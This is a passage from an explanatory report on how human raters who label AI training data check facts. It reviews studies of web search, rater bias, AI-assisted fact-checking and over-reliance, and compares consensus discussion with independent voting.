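Raters who reviewed shared links agreed with one another most, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' ratings less well than large groups who had searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links caused correlated errors. If a link misleads everyone who reads it, averaging their ratings won't remove the mistake. Ratings based on separate searches vary more, but more of their errors cancel out in the average.

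The price was also reasonable. Resnick and colleagues paid $0.50 per rating without research and $1 with it, so matching one journalist cost about $3.85 without research and $3.40 with it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. First, the journalists' own ratings correlated at only 0.65 with one another, so they are an imperfect gold standard. Second, the workers who had to search went through a harder qualifying process. About 28% of those assigned to that group qualified, compared with 41% in the group that did no research, so the remaining searchers may have been more diligent to begin with.

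The two sets of results could both be right, because correlation doesn't measure leniency. It measures whether a rater places articles in roughly the same order as the journalist does, with similar gaps between them. If searching raised every credibility rating by one point, the correlation wouldn't change, but more false articles would pass as true. Searching could therefore improve how raters rank articles while making them too lenient. Resnick and colleagues also required evidence from every searcher, which may have led to more careful searches than encouragement alone.

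Searching the web reduced belief in falsehoods in one small study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*. In it, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. On average, they rated the content's credibility at 2.2 before searching and 1.9 afterward. They already doubted the videos at the start, so the result may not apply to false claims that look plausible.

### How a search goes wrong

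The wording of a search query can be enough to mislead a rater. In study 5, Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' Google searches with a browser plug-in. About 9% of the queries were the headline or web address of the article being checked. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the searches found the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when that article was excluded.

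One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without it. Reliable publishers rarely use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returns pages by people who already accept the story. Participants with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste an article's headline or web address into the search engine.

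A rater who searches for a sentence from an AI response may find pages that appear to support it even when it is wrong. For example, "Suez Canal opened 1859" may bring up pages about the start of digging that year. Pasting in the user's question is usually safer, since a question like "When did the Suez Canal open?" doesn't assume a date.

Even a neutral query won't help if the web has little reliable material on the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. The increase in false belief in study 5 appeared among participants who saw lower-quality results. Among those whose top ten results all came from very reliable sites, searching had no measurable effect on belief in false articles. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who get good results may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that bad sources caused the false belief.

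Many AI errors are less prone to this problem than false news is. If a model gets a date wrong, there may be no websites that repeat the mistake. The risk is greater when the model learned a false claim from the web, because a rater who searches for the claim may find the same pages the model learned it from.

Raters may also stop at the first page that seems to settle the matter. For *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), online workers judged statements about the pandemic and gave a web page as evidence. About 40% chose the first search result, though 14% looked as far as the fourth page of results. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) repeated the task with further batches of workers, and less than 20% of the third batch chose the first result. The top result may be the best page available, but a rater who looks no further can't tell whether other sources disagree.

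*Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, an interview study of trainee science teachers, uses the term "stopping rules" for people's judgments about when they have checked enough. Teachers may set a stricter rule for classroom material than for private learning, because more depends on it. A rater's pay and deadline encourage stopping sooner. Professional fact-checkers leave the page they are judging and look at what other sites say about the claim and its author, a habit called lateral reading. Earlier research that Resnick and colleagues discuss found that students checked sources better after two 75-minute training sessions, so the skill can be taught fairly quickly.

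Pay can also leave little time for such checks. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), workers judged 11 statements, most by US and Australian politicians, and gave a source for each judgment. They received $1.50, and the researchers aimed to pay at least the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That implies about 12 minutes for the whole task, or roughly a minute per statement, and a background questionnaire took up some of that time. The workers agreed poorly with one another, but their combined judgments correlated well with experts' labels after the researchers merged some of the finer grades of truthfulness. None of the experiments described here varied the time limit alone, so they can't show how much accuracy GlobalLogic's raters would lose when their time is halved.

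For some questions, extra time doesn't help much. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. The researchers filtered out questions that non-experts found easy, so the gap between specialists and non-experts would be smaller on ordinary prompts. Still, the non-experts had time and search skills that many raters lack and could not make up for missing knowledge, which is a good reason to let raters skip questions.

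The strongest AI system in the original GPQA tests, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. Leading models have since scored higher than the human experts. A rater without specialist knowledge may therefore be checking an answer from a model that can answer questions on the subject far better than they can.

### Biases that a search may not remove

Raters' own views also affect how they judge evidence. Resnick and colleagues averaged the ratings of liberal and conservative workers separately. The correlation between the two groups' averages was 0.819 without a search, 0.876 with one and 0.904 with shared links. On political articles that Facebook had flagged for possible fact-checking, the workers' own searches raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81, but on a separate collection of popular news articles it stayed at 0.83. Roitero and colleagues also found that workers' backgrounds affected their judgments.

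Repetition adds a bias that has little to do with politics. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines and 45.3% of the new ones as true, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines.

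The same effect may influence RLHF raters. A rater who ranks several responses to one prompt can read the same false claim several times, and the claim may then seem true because it is familiar.

In a second test with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some of them to judge how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them. Repetition then had no effect on those moderators' belief in false headlines. This suggests that a labelling form should ask whether a response is accurate before asking whether it is engaging or well written, though nobody appears to have tested that order on RLHF raters.

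### When raters ask another AI model

Some projects ban chatbots from the checking process. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), which required data on how long people take to answer research questions, allowed several in-depth searches on Google or Bing but prohibited pasting the question into a chatbot. Raters who follow such a rule may still copy a language model's answer, because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links.

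It is not publicly known how often RLHF raters use chatbots or AI summaries to check facts. These tools may make the same mistakes as the model under review, since many language models learn from similar data. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims. A tool that misses 10% of errors at random will leave 10 of them. If the tool makes 50 of the same mistakes as the model, it will pass those 50 and miss 10% of the other 50, leaving 55 in total. Raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with one another, which makes the faulty labels look reliable.

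An AI system that searches for evidence can avoid some of these shared errors because it doesn't have to answer from memory. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SAFE, a method in which a language model splits a long answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each and decides whether the results support it. SAFE's verdicts matched existing human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the human label right in 19.

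If those 100 cases are typical, more than a fifth of the human labels were wrong. But the human raters had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the wider web, so some of the "wrong" labels may reflect a narrower source. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

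A chatbot that cites sources can help a rater too, if the rater opens them and looks for others. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults research science questions with Google and with Microsoft's Bing-Chat. Participants often checked whether the chatbot had summarised its sources correctly, instead of whether independent sources agreed. Some judged the cited sites by whether they recognised the names, without examining the sites. Many assumed that a machine would be right. All the participants conversed with the chatbot, but none used the conversation to test its credibility.

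These people were not paid raters, and the sessions took place in 2023, when few people had used such tools. People may have become more sceptical or more trusting since then. But the habit that Dabran-Zivan and colleagues observed would be a serious weakness in fact-checking, because a chatbot can summarise a bad source accurately.

A company could reduce this uncertainty by recording how each rater checked a claim. The form that Resnick and colleagues used collected the search terms and the best link. If the company added a field for any AI tool the rater consulted, it could compare labels based on separate sources with labels that all came from the same chatbot. Google DeepMind has tested what happens when raters are deliberately given AI assistance.

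## Showing raters evidence found by AI

An AI system can search the web much faster than a rater can. A company that wants better factual labels could let the AI label items by itself or have it pass what it finds to a rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both options at Google DeepMind and varied how much of the AI's work the raters saw. Their raters labeled the accuracy of single sentences instead of their preference between whole responses. But the sentences came from a real chatbot's answers, which makes the study more relevant to RLHF than most fact-checking research.

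The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label became the gold label. Jain and colleagues then hired less specialised raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. These raters, working alone and doing their own online research, matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. The majority label of five or six raters per sentence matched it 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%).

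The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, that the team had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. Like SAFE, Google DeepMind's earlier method, it checked each claim in a sentence by searching the web. It quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. That verdict matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, well above the rate for the majority vote of human raters.

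### Routing items between AI and human raters

The repeated runs also produced a confidence score, the share of runs that agreed with the final verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the score was 61%. The checker was right more often when its score was high, so Jain and colleagues used the score to choose between the AI's label and the human one, a method known as routing. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority label for the other 280 sentences.

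On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Switching to the human labels gave about 30 more correct labels and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the remaining 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time, and human raters could add little. When the raters for the 280 sentences also saw evidence found by the AI, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, though part of that gain may have come from practice.

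The team picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. A range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

Routing has worked less well on other tasks. Rishub Jain, who co-led the Google DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups with other AI models. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, far too small a gain to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was little help in finding those items. On the deception items, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

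The second follow-up found a larger possible gain from combining human and AI labels, but no reliable way to achieve it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected labels on 3,957 items from 416 raters. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items, and choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or the raters had one would have raised this to 78.0%. The rules they tested for choosing between the AI and the raters averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two, even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results. A company therefore needs to check, for each kind of task, that the AI's confidence falls when it is wrong.

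Preference comparisons often have no gold label to show whether the person or the AI chose better. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that works around this by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels. HyPER uses those predictions to decide which comparisons people should judge. Its tests covered reward models and the selection of the best response from several, but did not show whether the benefit carries over to training an AI model.

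### What the raters saw

In a second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. They divided the raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The others saw some of the AI's output in a blue box above the sentence, with warnings that it might mislead them.

For the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", the search results would be a list of queries, each with links and short extracts. The quotations would be a few passages from those extracts, perhaps including one that dates the opening to November 1869. The reasoning would be that this passage contradicts the sentence. The verdict would be "inaccurate", and the confidence score might be "low (60%)".

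The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences, with percentages where the paper states them. The last two columns separate the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
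| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change (68.7%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (73.3%) | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Search results, quotations and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| The same, with confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
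| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | No clear change (69.8%) | Better (86%) | Worse |
| The same, with confidence | No clear change | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change (64.9%) | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the group given search results and quotations was measurably more accurate overall than the unaided group. Unaided accuracy is listed as 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in the appendix. Only the lower figure fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts, so the gain was probably six points rather than four.

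This overall result is weaker than it looks because Jain and colleagues compared nine aided groups with the unaided one. If those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference this convincing about one time in five. The quotations group also did measurably better than only two of the other aided groups, the one given a verdict and confidence score and the one given opposing arguments. Raters' behavior when the AI was wrong is stronger evidence for showing quotations.

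Search results without selected quotations didn't help, although raters spent longer on them than on any other form of assistance. The AI seems to have helped by picking out the relevant passages.

The opposed arguments were a simple version of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Raters who saw these arguments were the least accurate group, though not measurably less accurate than the unaided group. This was hardly a fair test of debate, because the team hadn't trained the checker to argue for an assigned side. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, so many may have ignored it.

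### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Raters over-rely on an AI assistant when they follow its wrong answers. Jain and colleagues measured this by checking whether aided raters did worse than unaided ones on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. Raters under-rely on the assistant when they give a wrong label even though the AI had the right answer.

The AI was right about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong about 111. Where it was right, showing raters its reasoning with a verdict raised a typical rater's accuracy from 71.3% to 86%, or about 25 more correct labels. Since overall accuracy was 69.8%, accuracy where the AI was wrong must have fallen from 61.5% to about 45%, or about 18 fewer correct labels, which cancelled most of the gain. Showing quotations added about 14 correct labels where the AI was right and about 3 where it was wrong, though the gain of 3 could be chance.

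Quotations can help raters even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right passage but misread it. A rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. The AI's reasoning is harder to use when the verdict is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models' explanations typically present evidence for the answer given, and may not show how the model reached it.

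If raters kept behaving as they did in this experiment, showing them reasoning with a verdict would lead to more accurate labels than showing them quotations once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. Above about 76%, the AI's own labels would be more accurate than the raters' under either condition, so raters would hardly be needed. Showing the verdict would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between these figures. In a later experiment, Jain and colleagues varied the form of help according to the AI's confidence, which did no better than using one form throughout.

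Raters over-relied on the AI even though they had been warned that it was still learning and could make mistakes. Those who saw confidence scores also knew that the AI had low confidence on these sentences, since every score was 62% or lower. Some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right, but those who saw reasoning and a verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

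Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different kind of help. Their assistant showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, but did not show the AI's confidence. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% for unaided raters and 20.6% for raters who saw the candidates. On a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with the candidates. The assistant had produced the answers without searching the web, and a ready-made list may have discouraged raters from doing their own research. This evidence is weaker than Google DeepMind's because the records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random.

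Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for items on which the AI was unsure. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The help did no measurable harm here, but the raters improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers and did not become reliably better at catching its mistakes.

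Over-reliance also weakens the case for routing items to people. A company sends an item to a person because the person might notice something the AI missed, but if raters copy the AI's mistakes, their errors are correlated with the AI's and their labels add little to its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety research plan, had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

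### Evidence compared with explanations

Explanations may also do harm by replacing the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Everyone saw an AI verdict, with the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the AI had used. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

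Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one. But the explanations did not make people measurably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Participants accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

This partly conflicts with the Google DeepMind results, where reasoning and a verdict together did clear harm. The different tasks may explain this. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to trust the AI, which invites scrutiny, while Jain and colleagues asked whether a sentence was true. Warren and colleagues also gave everyone a verdict, so their experiment can't show what would happen without one. They designed it to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a smaller rise in over-reliance.

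*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is a more serious challenge to hiding the AI's conclusions. PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports on topics they had chosen from their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly on their own. AI agents then challenged the existing labels with a new verdict and written reasons, and the specialists decided whether each challenge was stronger than the current reasons. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%.

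These specialists saw both verdicts and reasons, and they improved a great deal. But they knew the subject and had committed to a label before they saw the AI's challenge. The agents also became more capable from round to round, and rechecking a claim may help regardless of the AI's output. The result shows that AI reasoning can help an expert settle a dispute, but it is weak grounds for showing a verdict to an ordinary rater who hasn't yet formed a view.

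### What changed as raters gained practice

The 91.3% result came from a follow-up in which Jain and colleagues collected more labels from raters who saw search results and quotations. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority label was right 84.5% of the time. Voting removed many errors even though every rater had seen the same quotations, which could have caused them all to make the same mistakes.

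The team had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before. Its raters may have had more practice than the unaided raters who produced the 89.3% figure, so the two-point difference can't be credited to the quotations alone.

A third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters from the same pool matched the gold label on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences they reached 74.1%, about the same as less practised raters had reached with quotations. Routing with unaided raters raised the overall figure from 89.3% to 90.3%. This was half the earlier gain, which had reached 91.3%, but it used no AI evidence and fewer raters per sentence.

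Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and routing with their help gave 90.5%. On the hard sentences, raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. In the second wave, the same display had made little difference overall. As raters improve, the AI corrects fewer of their mistakes, and following it when it is wrong is more likely to replace a correct answer of their own.

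Practice most likely explains the improvement, but the experiments did not isolate its effect. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime, and less able raters may have stopped taking part. It is therefore unclear how many hours of practice raters need before quotations stop helping them.

### How far the results apply

The gold labels are one source of doubt. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of them and found them very accurate, but they came from human raters doing web research, as did the labels being tested. If both groups misjudged the same sentences, the scoring would treat the people as right and the AI as wrong. This is most likely on the 280 hard sentences, where routing depends on people being better than the AI. The specialists' 60.8% in *DeepFact* shows how unreliable even expert labels can be, although claims in research reports are much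 harder to check than most chatbot sentences.

Checking a single sentence is also much simpler than making a typical RLHF comparison, which mixes facts with guidelines and taste. Quotations can settle a factual claim only after someone has chosen to check it, and they can't show how much an error should count against a more helpful answer. The researchers also removed any sentence that even one gold rater thought needed no fact-check, so the results don't cover judgments of taste.

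The Prolific raters had passed a general competence screen but were not selected for fact-checking skill. They also worked under less time pressure than many commercial raters. In the second wave they completed about 14 sentences per hour, or one every four minutes, and were told to value quality over quantity. The contractors described earlier may have little more than a minute per fact. Every form of AI help slowed the Prolific raters down, so a rater with a strict deadline might skip the quotations and read only the verdict, if one is shown.

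### What to show, and when to stop

For raters who are new to fact-checking, the best-supported choice is to show search results with a few selected quotations and leave out the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The quotations should appear on the same page as the task. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In their own study, which built the documents into the page, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The source should appear with each quotation. Warren and colleagues hid the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was trustworthy.

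Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the rater's own judgment before showing any advice. Jain and colleagues did not test this order in their fact-checking experiments, but asking first would also give the company the independent label it needs for a before-and-after comparison.

The company should keep testing the assistance after introducing it, using the randomised comparison described earlier but with separate results for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. If aided raters do worse than unaided raters on the items the AI got wrong, the display is too leading, even if overall accuracy has risen. If aided and unaided raters do equally well on both sets of items, the quotations are only taking up time, and the company can stop showing them to raters at that skill level.

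Such a test would need about 900 labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 67% to 73%, and more if a few raters supplied most of the labels. A company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the AI checker, since a new model makes different mistakes.

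## Settling disagreements through discussion

When two raters disagree about an item, some companies have them discuss it until they agree on a label. One rater has described how this worked on Google projects. The controlled evidence comes from crowdsourcing experiments in which raters labelled sentences, product reviews and word puzzles rather than pairs of AI responses.

### Consensus meetings at GlobalLogic

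Ten current and former GlobalLogic employees described their work for the *Guardian* article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025). One joined in spring 2024 and worked on five projects, including Gemini. She produced preference labels by reading a prompt and two responses and choosing the response that fitted the guidelines better. She also rated the chosen response for any violations.

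After raters submitted their labels, other raters labeled the same cases. If the labels didn't match, the raters held a consensus meeting to resolve the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

Bansal also quotes Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies the people behind AI systems. Researchers in the article say that working together can improve accuracy, but Casilli warned that people with more motivation or "stronger cultural capital" may sway the group. Cultural capital, such as education and a confident way of speaking, gives a rater standing with others even if the rater is wrong about the item.

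This account comes from one anonymous rater, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. It is good evidence that the meetings took place and that at least one person in them felt bullied, but it can't show how common the bullying was or whether it made the labels worse, since the domineering rater may often have been right. The same rater said that guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently, so some disputes may have been about which rule applied.

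### What is lost when raters copy one another

Suppose three raters each answer two-option factual questions correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of items, and exactly two are right on another 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, so the majority label is right 84.4% of the time.

If two of the three raters copy the third, the majority label is right only 75% of the time. Even one copier removes the gain from majority voting, because the copier and the copied rater always form a majority. Deferring to a colleague who is right 90% of the time would make sense, but raters in a meeting may defer to the most forceful person, who may be no more accurate than anyone else.

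Voting only helps when most raters are right. If a rule is so confusing that each rater is right on only 40% of the items it covers, a majority of three is right on 35% of them, and adding more raters makes the result worse. One rater who understands the rule can't fix those labels by voting, but might fix them by explaining the rule to the others.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people the same factual questions five times in a row. Between rounds, some participants saw other people's answers or the average answer, but no reasons for them. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole was no more accurate.

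In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Each group talked separately, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the others.

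*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), which tests discussion among AI models, describes the research on people as mixed. The innovation foundation Nesta is more optimistic in *To make better decisions find people to argue with*, which reports that most people fail a tricky reasoning problem alone, but soon all agree on the right answer if they can talk. Puzzles suit discussion unusually well because someone who has found the solution can show it to the others, who can check it themselves. This is somewhat true of labelling under a clear written rule, but not of estimating a number from memory.

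### Reading a colleague's argument

Crowdsourcing projects usually keep raters apart so that their errors stay independent. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites earlier experiments, including MicroTalk, in which raters labelled more accurately after seeing other raters' answers and arguments.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked raters whether a sentence shows that a certain person lived in a certain place. The official rules are harder than they look. A president counts as having lived in the country he or she leads, so a mention of "Botswana's President Ian Khama" is enough to show that Khama lived in Botswana. Working in a city doesn't count as living there. Raters also have to ignore anything they know from outside the sentence. This task most closely resembles the part of RLHF labelling that depends on a written guideline.

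The full procedure had three steps:

1. Assess. The rater reads the sentence and gives an independent label.
2. Justify. The rater writes a reason for the label.
3. Reconsider. The rater reads an argument for the opposite answer, written by an earlier rater, and decides whether to change the label.

The raters never met or exchanged messages. In the main test, the 51 raters who only assessed the sentences were right 59% of the time, while the 116 who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time.

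Reading counterarguments accounted for less than half of the gain. The raters in the second group were already right 66% of the time before they reconsidered their answers. Having to write down a reason may have made them more careful, though Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Reading the counterarguments added about 5 points.

Even those 5 points depended on good arguments. The researchers took these arguments from the most accurate raters in an earlier run, whom they could identify only because they had gold labels. In an early prototype, almost as many raters switched away from correct answers after reading bad arguments as switched to correct answers after reading good ones.

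More persuasive arguments aren't necessarily more useful either. In another test, raters changed their labels 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments, compared with 20% after reading other raters' arguments. Yet the share of changes that led to a correct label was about the same. Accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the raters', a difference that could be due to chance.

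Drapeau and colleagues also tried showing raters arguments for both answers before they had given any label, which didn't help. The Google DeepMind raters who saw two opposing AI arguments also read them before committing to a view, and they did no better than unaided raters.

Since arguments take time to write and read, the money could instead pay for more independent labels. To compare the two options, the researchers simulated hiring raters on a budget of up to $1.20 per sentence. Simple majority voting reached 58% accuracy, and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable raters reached 64%. MicroTalk reached 84%, but only after the researchers had screened out raters who wrote simple explanations. Beyond the first three or four raters, extra votes barely improved accuracy, because the majority was wrong on too many sentences. The researchers had picked the sentences that earlier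 raters found hardest, so the results may not hold for easier ones.

### Arguing in real time

A rater who reads a stored argument can't question the person who wrote it. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) therefore paired raters who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window. On the sentence task, the chat opened with the reasons both raters had written earlier. Either rater could end the chat by reporting that they had agreed or that agreement was impossible.

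The raters had passed a quiz on the rules and answered every gold question correctly. They had also practised telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers gave each rule a short name, such as "NonCountry", so raters could cite it quickly.

Discussion raised the average rater's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on 23 difficult sentences, most of which MicroTalk had also used. A comparison group of 12 raters used MicroTalk's procedure on the same sentences and improved by 6.8 points.

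That 6.8 can't be compared directly with MicroTalk's original 20%. The 20% is a relative increase between two separate groups of raters, so it includes any gain from writing down reasons. The 6.8 is the difference in percentage points between the same raters' labels before and after reconsidering. The comparable figure in the original experiment is the rise from 66% to 71%, so the two experiments roughly agree.

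Chen and colleagues read the discussion transcripts from the sentence task and found that raters who changed their minds had been convinced by an argument in 79% of cases and had learned something about the rules in 18%. Raters who had taken part in discussions later scored 73.9% on new sentences without help, compared with 66.7% for raters who had not, but that difference could be due to chance.

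The second task was a word puzzle based on the board game *Codenames*. In a simple example, the rater must choose between "business", "card" and "knot". The answer should relate to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the best answer is "card". Twelve raters answered seven harder puzzles with up to ten options each. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% (83 of 84 answers) afterward.

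Those 84 answers weren't independent. Each rater had about six discussions on average, and some repeated an argument they had heard in an earlier one, so a single good explanation could reach most of the group, as could a convincing mistake. The researchers had also made sure that every puzzle had one best answer that experts accepted, which is true of few comparisons of AI responses. Raters earned an extra $0.25 if they held that answer at the end of a discussion.

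Discussion was also slow and expensive. On the sentence task, it took an average of 225 seconds of a rater's time, compared with 14 seconds to read a stored argument and reconsider. Each participant received $0.50 for a discussion and $0.05 for an ordinary label, so a discussion between two raters cost as much as 20 labels. Chen and colleagues think having raters argue is probably unnecessary for ordinary training data, where more labels, even if noisier, may be better value. They recommend it for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. In RLHF, that would mean using it mainly for gold labels.

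### Discussion in small groups

In the largest of these experiments, raters were allowed to keep disagreeing. For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 raters and analysed 308 group discussions. Some groups decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place. Others decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, which is much more subjective.

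Raters first labelled ten items alone and highlighted the words that supported each choice. The system then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. If someone dropped out, the remaining two could continue if they disagreed. The members argued by text under pseudonyms, in two rounds an hour apart. Each then chose one of the two original labels or "irresolvable", without seeing the others' final answers.

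Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 sentences that had gold labels. The researchers compared it with two shorter procedures. In one, 24 raters simply reconsidered their labels. In the other, 26 raters saw who had agreed and disagreed with them but couldn't discuss it. Neither procedure produced a measurable improvement, and raters who discussed the sentences did better than both groups. The two groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the direct comparison supports the view that exchanging arguments mattered more than learning that someone disagreed.

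The scoring may exaggerate the improvement because the researchers left out labels that raters had changed to "irresolvable". If a rater gets six out of ten sentences right and then marks two of the wrong ones as irresolvable, the score rises from 60% to 75% (six out of eight), although the rater hasn't corrected anything.

Groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct label, when one member wrote much more than another. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of reaching agreement are about 60% lower when a group's quietest member writes four-fifths as much as its most talkative one than when the quietest member writes a fifth as much. If the more balanced group does agree, the odds that its label is correct are also lower, by almost 90%.

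These estimates are imprecise, and the second is barely statistically significant. They also don't show that one-sided discussions cause better labels. A rater who spots the decisive phrase may explain it at length while the others simply accept it, whereas a hard case may keep everyone writing. Still, the result complicates the GlobalLogic rater's complaint, because a label isn't necessarily worse when one person does most of the talking. It depends on whether the others are persuaded by the argument or defer to the person making it.

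Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed their dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Groups that did agree were less likely to be right if members felt that the case needed expertise they lacked. This fits the GPQA results on web search, where time and effort didn't make up for missing knowledge.

### Whether the groups avoided groupthink

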